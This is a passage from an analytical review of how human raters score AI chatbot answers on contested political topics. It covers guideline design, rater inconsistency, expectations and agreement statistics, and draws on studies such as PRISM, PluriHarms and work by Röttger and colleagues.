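| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
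| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Röttger and colleagues compared raters who gave their personal views on posts with raters who got a short definition and raters who got detailed guidelines. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was almost four times as high with detailed guidelines as with personal views. The group with a short definition was asked a question that sounded like a request to apply a rule, but its members agreed no more than the people giving their personal views, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views. The same probably happens when a form asks for the "quality" of an AI answer and adds a few lines of explanation.

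### Asking about facts and asking about rules

A company might try to keep raters' opinions out of its ratings by asking them only factual questions, such as whether an answer expresses an opinion, and then using their responses to decide which answers broke its rules. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this gives different results from asking people directly whether a rule was broken.

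The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy for school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments. Twenty people who had not seen the code marked which of the three features each item had, and the researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. Twenty others saw the code, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their verdict.

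In all four settings, people who saw the rule found fewer violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same answer. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. People who saw the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. For meals, the two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 38 percent of items, and on 63 percent of the items where people had disagreed most about the features.

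Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. It remained when the people who judged features were told the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did changing whether people gave their verdict before or after judging the features. The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone seemed worse than misdescribing an object.

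A short calculation shows how this could work. If a wrong "yes" costs $c_1$ and a wrong "no" costs $c_0$, a person should answer yes only when the probability that yes is correct exceeds

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_0}$$

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for reporting a violation is 50 percent certainty. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 67 percent. A rater who is 60 percent sure that an answer expresses an opinion on immigration would then tick "expresses an opinion" but wouldn't report a breach of a rule against expressing opinions.

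OpenAI's yes-or-no checks for InstructGPT asked raters about features of an answer, such as whether it expressed an opinion. A company that treated every "yes" as a violation would probably count more violations than if it asked raters directly whether the answer broke a rule. The gap may be smaller for AI answers than for school meals, because it was fairly small for comments, the only texts in the experiment. Raters may also feel less need to be lenient towards a machine than towards a person.

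Balagopalan and colleagues call their questions about features "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently. Balagopalan and colleagues would also count Röttger's question about the criteria for hate speech as descriptive, because it is about what a post is, not whether the post breaks a rule.

### How companies choose raters and write their rules

OpenAI narrowed the range of judgement among its InstructGPT raters by screening candidates before they started work. Ouyang and colleagues first labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, marking anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including political and sexual material. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with those labels, and how closely the candidate's rankings of ordinary answers matched the researchers' own. They looked for roughly 75 percent agreement on both, though the final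 selection was partly subjective. Candidates who often disagreed with the researchers about what was sensitive were therefore less likely to be hired.

The contractors who passed this screening agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a separate group who had never taken it, so the selection did not produce an unusually uniform team. But only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model involved sensitive content, so we can't tell from these figures whether the screening narrowed judgement on contested topics.

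While collecting training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A useful answer to a dangerous request could therefore rank near the top in training and near the bottom in evaluation, even if no contractor had changed their mind about it. OpenAI also told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which the researchers suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions.

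Much of what is publicly known about later rules on political topics comes from documents that journalists obtained. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes February 2025 training material for the "tutors" who rate and improve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the article, xAI told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and listed subjects that Grok should avoid unless prompted, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism. The list amounts to a company rule about which topics are acceptable, which raters would otherwise decide for themselves.

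According to CBS News, the xAI documents also told tutors that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. To apply the second instruction, a tutor has to decide which debates have two defensible sides, and supporters and opponents of a policy will often decide differently. A prescriptive instruction can therefore bring the rater's own view of the issue back into the score.

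Four anonymous xAI workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to favour right-wing beliefs, and one thought the company was filtering out left-leaning tutors. xAI did not respond to the outlet's questions. These impressions don't establish whom the company selected or why, and the documents are better evidence of what it asked for.

In September 2025, Politico reported on guidelines that Apple's contractor Transperfect gave to about 200 raters in Barcelona. MobileSyrup (2025) describes two versions, one from 2024 and one introduced shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. The newer version called for more care with diversity programmes, elections and vaccines. According to Particle News's summary of Politico's report, the update also added Gaza and Taiwan to the list of sensitive topics and removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism".

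9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* reports that Apple rejected the claim that politics had driven the changes. According to AppleInsider, both companies denied a change in "policy" but did not deny that they update the guidelines regularly. Whatever the motive, the update affects how an evaluator should interpret the ratings. If raters marked more vaccine questions as sensitive in 2025 than in 2024, they may have been following a new list without changing their own views.

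### Unclear standards and short deadlines

Detailed guidelines are of little use to raters who don't have time to read them. The most direct evidence about working conditions comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The survey results may not represent the whole workforce, because the organizers recruited participants through social media and worker networks, and a union has an interest in documenting poor conditions.

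Only 14 percent of respondents thought their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to remain in good standing, while 50 percent found the requirements somewhat unclear and 36 percent very unclear. Nearly a third had been suspended. This gives raters a reason to guess which score a checker expects, even if the instructions on the form are to give their own opinion. A former worker for the rating platform Outlier complained that the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective".

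About 69 percent of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those workers thought the targets were often too short to do the work accurately. One described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A rater with so little time can't check whether an answer about immigration represents both sides accurately, and may instead judge it by its length or confident tone, which earlier experiments linked to higher ratings.

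Workers also complained about the instructions. A fact checker in Florida said the guidelines were revised three or four times in quick succession, and a worker in Texas had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the answers.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialized answers when they lacked the expertise, and instead encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. A score for a response about abortion law might then reflect the answer's tone and organization but not its legal claims, and readers couldn't tell this from the score.

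None of this shows how much time pressure changes a rating, because the survey did not compare scores from hurried and unhurried raters.

### What raters did with a 300-line definition

If vague rules leave too much to the rater, the obvious remedy is to make them more precise. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (May 2026), Berlin and Swanda of Cisco's AI security division tested very detailed definitions of harmful content. They used separate documents for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Each contained required elements, decision steps, borderline cases and worked examples. The one on harassment was more than 300 lines long.

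The wording of a category's definition can greatly change how conversations are labeled. The researchers had the same model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations under several definitions of each category, including ones published by OpenAI and Meta. For non-violent crime, switching definitions changed the label for 21 to 59 percent of conversations, depending on the pair compared. A short definition, for example, leaves open whether the category includes copyright infringement.

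Four people also labelled the conversations using the full documents. The researchers counted how often three of these raters were not unanimous on whether someone was trying to cause or obtain harm, and did the same for three models from different companies reading the same documents.

| Category | Three people not unanimous, per 1,000 conversations | Three models not unanimous, per 1,000 conversations |
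|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

With 392 conversations, the gap is about two conversations for harassment and about four for hate speech. Only non-violent crime shows a large gap, of roughly 85.

Berlin and Swanda then examined all 91 cases in which most of the human raters disagreed with most of the models. They found two recurring errors in the human labels. The raters often assigned a conversation to a single category, such as financial harm, when the rules required them to judge each category separately. They also reacted to alarming content without working through the decision steps. For instance, they flagged political criticism of public figures and death threats with no identifiable target.

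The second error is more relevant to contested topics. A rater who dislikes an attack on a politician may label it as harassment even when the written definition excludes it. Berlin and Swanda argue that the documents are too long to hold in mind, so people rely on intuition. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models did better by applying the rules more consistently or by having the whole text available for every decision.

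Agreement among models doesn't prove accuracy, since three models can make the same mistake. The human raters also hadn't entirely ignored the documents. For non-violent crime, their labels were closer to GPT-5.4's labels when it was given the full document than when it was given any of the shorter definitions.

Even the models still disagreed in 191 cases from a separate set of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers checked a sample by hand. Most of those they checked were ambiguous, with each model citing a different rule from the same document. A person could settle them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, which the rules didn't specify.

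### Expectations as an unwritten instruction

A rater who has heard that a chatbot is the best available may hold its answers to a higher standard, or may be readier to admire them. One who has heard that it is politically biased may look for bias. Either expectation can affect the score, as a written instruction could, even if the rating form doesn't mention it.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues separated what people heard about a model from how capable it was. They gave each of 162 Americans one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. A web page introduced the model by name and showed scores for its abilities. The description was accurate for a third of participants, named a more capable model for another third, and named a less capable one for the rest. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a job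 application message and invent funny acronyms.

Before starting the tasks, people who expected a better model than they had rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Their average ratings for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 on a five-point scale. After the tasks, both groups' opinions had become more accurate, but the people with inflated expectations still rated their models higher, even though they had used weaker models on average.

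The model's real capability affected the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored, but the description had no clear effect. Changes in a person's opinion of the model were closely associated with whether it had met their expectations (standardized coefficients of 0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence). The quality of their work did not predict these changes (−0.01 and 0.11, neither distinguishable from zero).

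The study is stronger evidence that expectations matter than that performance doesn't. GPT-5's scores correlated with human judgements at only about 0.30, roughly as closely as the human judges' scores correlated with one another. Such a noisy measure would hide part of any real link with performance. Whether a model "met expectations" is also close in meaning to whether a person's opinion of it improved. Morabito and colleagues did not test contested topics, and participants rated the model as a whole, not individual answers.

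DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a larger experiment on political expectations, reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT in December 2025 or January 2026, in which it tried to change their mind.

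Beforehand, one group saw a blank screen. A second group read that AI models can be biased and that developers try to correct this. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The stronger of these two warnings included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

On a scale from 0 to 4, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the group that saw no message and by 0.86 in the group that saw the stronger partisan warning, a 28 percent reduction in persuasion. The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23 percent. The effects of both partisan warnings differed significantly from that of the general message about bias, so the claim that ChatGPT favoured the other party seems to have mattered more than the mention of bias.

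People who saw the stronger warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, by about 0.3 standard deviations. In one sense this was accurate, because it had persuaded them less. But they had also argued with it more, so they read different replies from the group without a warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison therefore show that a political expectation can change both a conversation and how people assess it, but they do not show how much it would change the rating of an identical answer.

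PARETO and Arena reduce this problem by hiding which model wrote each answer. Hiding the name won't help if raters recognize a model's style, and it doesn't remove a general belief that chatbots lean left or right. A rater who expects every chatbot to oppose their party can still apply that expectation to an anonymous answer about gun control.

### What strict rules gain and lose

Detailed guidelines raised agreement among raters, which is a gain if the aim is to enforce a policy, because two people who post the same thing should get the same treatment. But the raters were agreeing about what someone else's definition of hate speech covered, which doesn't mean they had come to share a view of it.

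On a contested topic, the person who writes the definition may decide which side's answers score well before any rater sees them. If a company turned the CoVal criterion about affirming same-sex relationships into a rule, a conservative rater who followed it would give full marks to an answer they considered wrong. The scores would be consistent, and an analyst could easily mistake them for evidence that people across the political spectrum liked the answer.

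Röttger and colleagues point out that written rules have an advantage because people can read them and object. This works only if the rules are public. Journalists obtained the xAI and Apple documents through leaks, and Berlin and Swanda withheld their rules because these describe harmful behaviour in detail. Users of a model trained under secret rules can't tell whether its caution about vaccines came from the judgements of thousands of raters or from a paragraph in a manual.

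Open questions keep the raters' opinions in the data but don't show what criteria they used. The evaluator also needs many raters for each answer to learn how common each view is, and Röttger and colleagues put the number at dozens, if not hundreds. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, which is too few to show a range of opinion.

A detailed rule is the better choice for a company deciding what its own chatbot may discuss, as long as the company reports the scores as measures of compliance with that rule. Raters have to be free to apply their own standards if the scores are meant to support a claim about which answers the public prefers. A general request for "quality" with a page of loose advice serves neither purpose well, because raters will probably apply their own views while the scores appear to reflect a shared standard.

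## Whether the same rater would give the same score again

Marta, one of the invented raters, supports adoption by same-sex couples but gave an answer in favour of it a 2. If she read the same answer a month later, she might give it a 3 or a 4 without having changed her mind about adoption. *Test-retest consistency* is how similar a rater's scores for the same item are on different occasions. In the equation, the error term $e_{ij}$ includes whatever differs between the two occasions. Most rating datasets contain only one score per rater for each answer, which isn't enough to measure this error.

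### Opinions that people form while answering

Survey researchers met this problem decades before chatbots. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, compared the same Americans' answers to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, a person's earlier answer poorly predicted the later one. If people had been changing their minds, answers four years apart should have been less alike than answers two years apart, but on some questions they were just as similar. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion on these questions and replied more or less at random. People may give such replies, called *non-attitudes*, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Other political scientists later blamed vague questions for much of the instability.

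Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, proposed that most people are in conflict with themselves over most political issues. They answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads at that moment. Suppose three-quarters of the considerations that a person holds about immigration favour one side, and the person's answer follows whichever one comes to mind. The chance of getting the same answer on two occasions is then

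$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

A person who clearly leans one way can still give contradictory answers more than a third of the time. Someone with evenly divided considerations would match their earlier answer half the time, as often as a person with no opinion who tosses a coin. Zaller later acknowledged that the model in his 1992 book overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape, and a lifelong opponent of abortion probably has such an attitude.

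Psychologists found a similar instability in choices between gambles. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people often chose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. A fixed ranking of the two bets can't produce both results. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ranking beforehand and instead form a *constructed preference* during the task, based on whatever the task draws their attention to.

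If PRISM's raters show the same reversals as the gamblers, a ranking based on their scores for AI answers could differ from one based on their choices between those answers.

### Balanced or evasive

A rater may have held the same position on abortion for decades without ever considering how a chatbot should answer a question about it. Such a rater has a stable view of the issue but has to work out on the spot how to judge the answer. This is difficult with neutral answers because a reader can reasonably see the same paragraph as balanced or evasive.

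One PRISM participant asked whether the rapper Kanye West was a good role model. The model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character requires carefully considering their statements and actions over time. The participant scored this reply 87 and an identical copy 54. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the reply seemed balanced in one case and noncommittal in the other. In terms of the equation, the weight on neutrality changed, while the rater's opinion of West may have stayed the same.

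This could also help explain why PRISM's raters tended to reject both opinionated and noncommittal answers. Some may have had both objections and applied whichever came to mind.

### Four kinds of response and four checks

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds. Genuine preferences carry the most information about what a rater values, though some are still unsettled. Constructed preferences carry some information, and non-attitudes carry none. Measurement artifacts occur when a rater is confused about the task or doesn't read the answer.

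A single score can't show which kind it is, so the researchers compare scores from the same person under different conditions. They check whether the score stays similar when the person sees the same item at another time, the same content in different words, or the same answers in a different order. A fourth check compares different items that involve the same value. For repeated items, a rater's consistency is the share of pairs in which the two scores are close:

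$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,c_1) - r_a(x,c_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

*X* is the set of items that rater *a* scored twice, $r_a(x,c_1)$ and $r_a(x,c_2)$ are the two scores for item *x*, and $\tau$ is the largest difference that still counts as consistent, for example 15 points out of 100. The bracketed term is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The checks can't detect a failure of measurement invariance, in which raters consistently apply different meanings of a word such as "helpful".

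### Repeated exchanges in PRISM

The researchers report 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20 percent), the scores were at least 15 points apart. They also used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. There, 240 of 673 pairs of similar prompts (36 percent) had scores at least 15 points apart.

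Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers, and in 44 of those both answers came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined these 44 pairs by hand. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average.

| Subject of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
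| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taste or personal judgement | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics or politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

In one non-attitude, a rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. One artifact was a reply that merely repeated the user's question, and the same person scored it 47 and 1. The unsettled preference concerned a reply in which the model agreed with a user that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The rater scored that reply 63 and 85.

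The researchers acknowledge that the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because they selected these cases for being inconsistent. Only four cases involved ethics or politics, and none of those was a non-attitude. The non-attitudes, which made up 57 percent of the cases, all came from greetings, thanks and factual questions.

The classification was also partly circular. To decide whether a case was a non-attitude, the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about that content. A greeting was almost certain to fail this test, so the strong link between subject and category is weak evidence that the categories are real.

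Some of the scores were probably also given on the same occasion. After the opening turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same model together. In one of the 44 cases, a model replied to a user's thanks for advice about investing. That reply is unlikely to have come up word for word in two separate conversations, so the rater probably gave both scores, 100 and 50, on the same screen. If so, the difference suggests carelessness, or a belief that the two scores had to differ, more than a change of mind over time.

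Kirk and colleagues looked at a different set of 44 cases in which one person scored identical answers, usually from two related models. They included every case they found, whatever the difference in scores. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean range of 35.4 when different people scored the same exchange. One participant gave 5 and 6 to copies of a neutral answer about trans women in professional sport. Another gave 33 and 32 to copies of an answer that declined to say whether Donald Trump should go to jail. Participants could usually see both copies at once, which made it easier to be consistent, so the figures probably understate how much scores would change after a month. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as a tie.

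Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs. This figure probably doesn't describe repeated ratings. Their appendix lists 43,933 pairs with similar prompts, and in about 55 percent of them the scores differ by at least 15 points. PRISM contains 42,306 comparisons between different models' answers to the same opening prompt. If most of the 43,933 pairs are those comparisons, many of the "inconsistencies" are people preferring one answer to another.

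### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to test the effect of wording. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. They considered three pairs equivalent and expected one prompt in each of the other four to receive a higher harm score.

For pairs of equivalent prompts, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's output while disabling its safety systems. When one prompt should have seemed more harmful, raters scored the other as more harmful by over 15 points in 8 percent of comparisons.

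A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. The researcher paired a reactor prompt that asked for steps to "manually override" controls while "ignoring alarms" with one that asked for a plan to "maximize reactor power output". The second sounds more like engineering, and raters as a group scored it 15 points lower. Some raters may have seen a real difference in intent.

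The 240 differences also include cases where raters did what the researchers expected. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 of them (44 percent). A better estimate of inconsistency from this test is 78 of the 673 comparisons (12 percent), in which raters either gave equivalent prompts scores more than 30 points apart or scored the less harmful prompt clearly higher.

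As a further check, Ghafouri and colleagues ran a small survey in which two of the 15 participants (about 13 percent) gave noticeably different scores to equivalent wordings.

### What happens without the least consistent raters

To find out whether inconsistency affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an *inconsistency ratio* for raters in PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variance expected from a random selection of the same person's scores:

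$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random selection}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores for a theme vary about as much as scores for unrelated prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. Those with ratios below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes group verdicts more lenient.

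The paper also reports a simulation of small panels, which repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50 for harm. According to the paper, removing the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But in the appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from the full group on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent seems to come from adding these two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent.

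A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether raters would repeat their scores. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that ranged from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give different scores to prompts within the same theme. Suppose two raters judge the same five prompts about self-harm, and the expected variance of a random selection is 1,000 for both.

| Rater | Scores for the five prompts | Average | Variance | Ratio |
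|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 84, 88, 92, 96, 100 | 92 | 32 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 800 | 0.80 |

Both raters rank the prompts in the same order, and both might give exactly the same scores a year later. But the lenient rater's ratio is still 25 times as high as the other rater's, so the lenient rater would be among the first removed.

Raters who score near the top of a scale also have less room to vary. Scores that average 90 out of 100 can have a standard deviation of at most 30, compared with 50 for scores that average 50. Dividing by a person's overall variance only partly corrects for this, because a strict rater may score every prompt about self-harm near 100 and still use the whole scale for other subjects. Removing people with high ratios may therefore remove a more lenient view of harm along with some random error, and the 13-point difference doesn't show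 how much of each was removed.

Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. If the ratio did measure unreliable judgement, a company couldn't avoid the problem by choosing raters with particular backgrounds. The analysis covered 97 raters, so it could have missed small effects.

### Objections and replies

Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation for inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and who were consistent on clear-cut items. It also varied with content and wording, which they think carelessness alone would not explain. But someone can pass an attention check without reading every answer carefully, and people may pay less attention to a greeting than to an argument about politics. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in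 RLHF* (2025) gives another reason to suspect inattention. In its researchers' experience with platforms such as Prolific, which supplied the raters for both datasets, low-confidence responses often come from disengaged or hurried participants, not from people who are truly undecided.

Another objection is that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that different kinds of response should be treated differently, with non-attitudes left out and constructed preferences perhaps given less weight. They add that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to errors that tend towards leniency. The first argument is sound, but the second depends on the inconsistency ratio.

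Errors can average out across many ratings, but averaging doesn't remove an effect that pushes most raters in the same direction, a point that Ghafouri and colleagues make about wording and context. There is evidence of both in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), in which outside raters scored PRISM answers again. When they read the answers as text, their average differed from the original participants' by 0.41 points, too little to distinguish from zero. When raters heard the answers as audio, the average was 7.3 points higher than the original.

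They also respond to three practical objections. Checking every rating would be expensive, but they argue that even a small set of repeated items would help. Human ratings may matter less as developers find other ways to train models, but the researchers expect them to remain central to safety, personalization and evaluation. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across rating datasets or how much they affect finished models. The researchers did not test whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

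### Repeat judgements in other studies

Studies that deliberately repeat items show more clearly how consistent raters are over time, though the ones below are small and don't concern contested topics. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

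*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) reports how well experts agreed with their own earlier judgements of film descriptions for blind audiences. For overall quality, agreement corrected for chance was 0.72 for the Italian expert and 0.80 for the German one, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was also fairly high for grammar errors but much lower for more subjective faults, at 0.29 for poor descriptions of characters and 0.04, barely above chance, for missing context. A rater's overall score may therefore be fairly stable even when the reasons given for it are not. Judging whether an answer about immigration "leaves out important context" seems more like judging these subjective faults than judging grammar.

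Judgements also become less stable when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had people compare five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles, with every pair written by the same two models. Raters picked the same model only 46 percent of the time. The summaries changed from pair to pair, so some of this inconsistency reflects real differences in the text. Two balanced answers about gun control can be just as alike, and a rater forced to choose between them may do so almost at random.

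### How chance widens the gap between view and score

Instability makes the relationship between people's opinions and their ratings look weaker than it is. If $\rho_v$ is the test-retest correlation of people's issue positions and $\rho_s$ that of their scores, and the errors are unrelated, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_v\,\rho_s}$$

If the true correlation between raters' positions and their scores is 0.6, and the test-retest correlation is 0.8 for positions and 0.5 for scores, a researcher would observe a correlation of only 0.38. Someone could easily mistake the lower figure for evidence that raters had set their opinions aside.

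Chance can also make individual supporters look dissatisfied. Suppose 1,000 people agree with an answer, and each would give it an average of 70 out of 100 if they could score it afresh many times. If each person's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 91 people will score it below 50 on any given day. An analyst might look for a reason why these 91 people support the position but dislike the answer, and many of them could probably give one if asked. But if they scored it again, only about eight of the 91 would be expected to go below 50 a second time. If all 91 had a lasting objection, such as a dislike of preachy endings, most would give it another low score.

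Random error can't explain the 0.27 swing in PARETO, however, because it would have raised and lowered scores about equally.

Constructed preferences could still affect the size of such a swing. If people state their position on abortion just before they score an answer about it, that position may be on their minds and increase the pull of agreement, $b_i$. The same people might give more weight to clarity if the previous question had been about good writing.

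## What disagreement between raters shows and hides

Two raters can each be consistent and still give the same answer opposite scores. Researchers usually summarize such differences as a single number for *inter-rater agreement*, which measures how closely different people's scores for the same items match, corrected for chance. On a contested topic, a low number can come from careful raters on opposite sides, though researchers often treat it as a sign of bad data.

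### Krippendorff's alpha

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement, $D_o$, is the average difference between two scores for the same item. The expected disagreement, $D_e$, is the average difference between two scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. On numerical scales, alpha uses squared differences, so a 1 and a 5 count as 16 times as far apart as a 4 and a 5. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.8.

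Suppose ten people rate two answers about gun control, one arguing for stricter laws and one against. Five raters support stricter laws and five oppose them. Each rater gives a 5 to the answer they agree with and a 1 to the other.

| Answer | Five supporters | Five opponents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| For stricter laws | 5 each | 1 each | 3 |
| Against stricter laws | 1 each | 5 each | 3 |

The ten scores for either answer form 45 pairs, and 25 of those pairs consist of a 1 and a 5. All 20 scores together form 190 pairs, of which 100 consist of a 1 and a 5. Every mismatch is the same size, so the size cancels out:

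$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{25/45}{100/190} \approx -0.06$$

Alpha for the whole panel is slightly below zero because the panel is small, and it would be closer to zero in a larger panel with the same even split. Alpha is 1 among the five supporters alone, and also among the five opponents alone. An evaluator applying the usual standard would discard these ratings, even though none of the raters was careless.

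High agreement can be just as misleading. If the evaluator dropped the five opponents, alpha would rise from −0.06 to 1, but the scores would reflect only the supporters' preferences. The averages are also misleading, because both answers average 3, the same as an answer that all ten raters scored 3.

Real panels often have low alphas too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for people choosing between AI answers, which is typical of subjective tasks. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), small teams looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Their alphas ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 with the same task and guidelines, mainly because of who was on each team. A single alpha therefore reflects the particular group of raters as much as the task.

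### Error and ambiguity

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, traces disagreement to the item, the task or the rater, and separates random from systematic variation. On contested topics, it helps to distinguish disagreement caused by error, ambiguity in the item, different readings of the question, and different values. Alpha alone can't separate these causes, but there is a different test for each.

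An evaluator can detect error by giving the same person the same item twice, since a careless slip rarely recurs. Without repeated items, statistical models can estimate each rater's reliability from how often that person agrees with others. Most of these models assume that every item has one correct label, so they can underestimate the reliability of a rater who holds a different view.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, tested how well models estimate raters' reliability, using 150 simulated raters. A fifth of the raters belonged to a minority that genuinely disagreed with the majority on some items. A standard model's estimates correlated at 0.58 with the raters' true reliability. The researchers' own model, which allows each group its own correct label, reached 0.81. It assumes that attentive members of a group all agree with one another, as the simulated raters were designed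 to do, but real people often disagree within groups. With real ratings, the model helped to predict judgements of politeness but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases in which raters preferred different AI answers and found that the prompt often allowed several valid interpretations. If a user asks whether abortion is legal without naming a country, one answer may cover Texas and another France, and raters may reasonably disagree about which is better. Researchers can test for this by adding the missing information and collecting new scores. If disagreement then falls among both supporters and opponents, the prompt was the cause.

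### Different readings of the question

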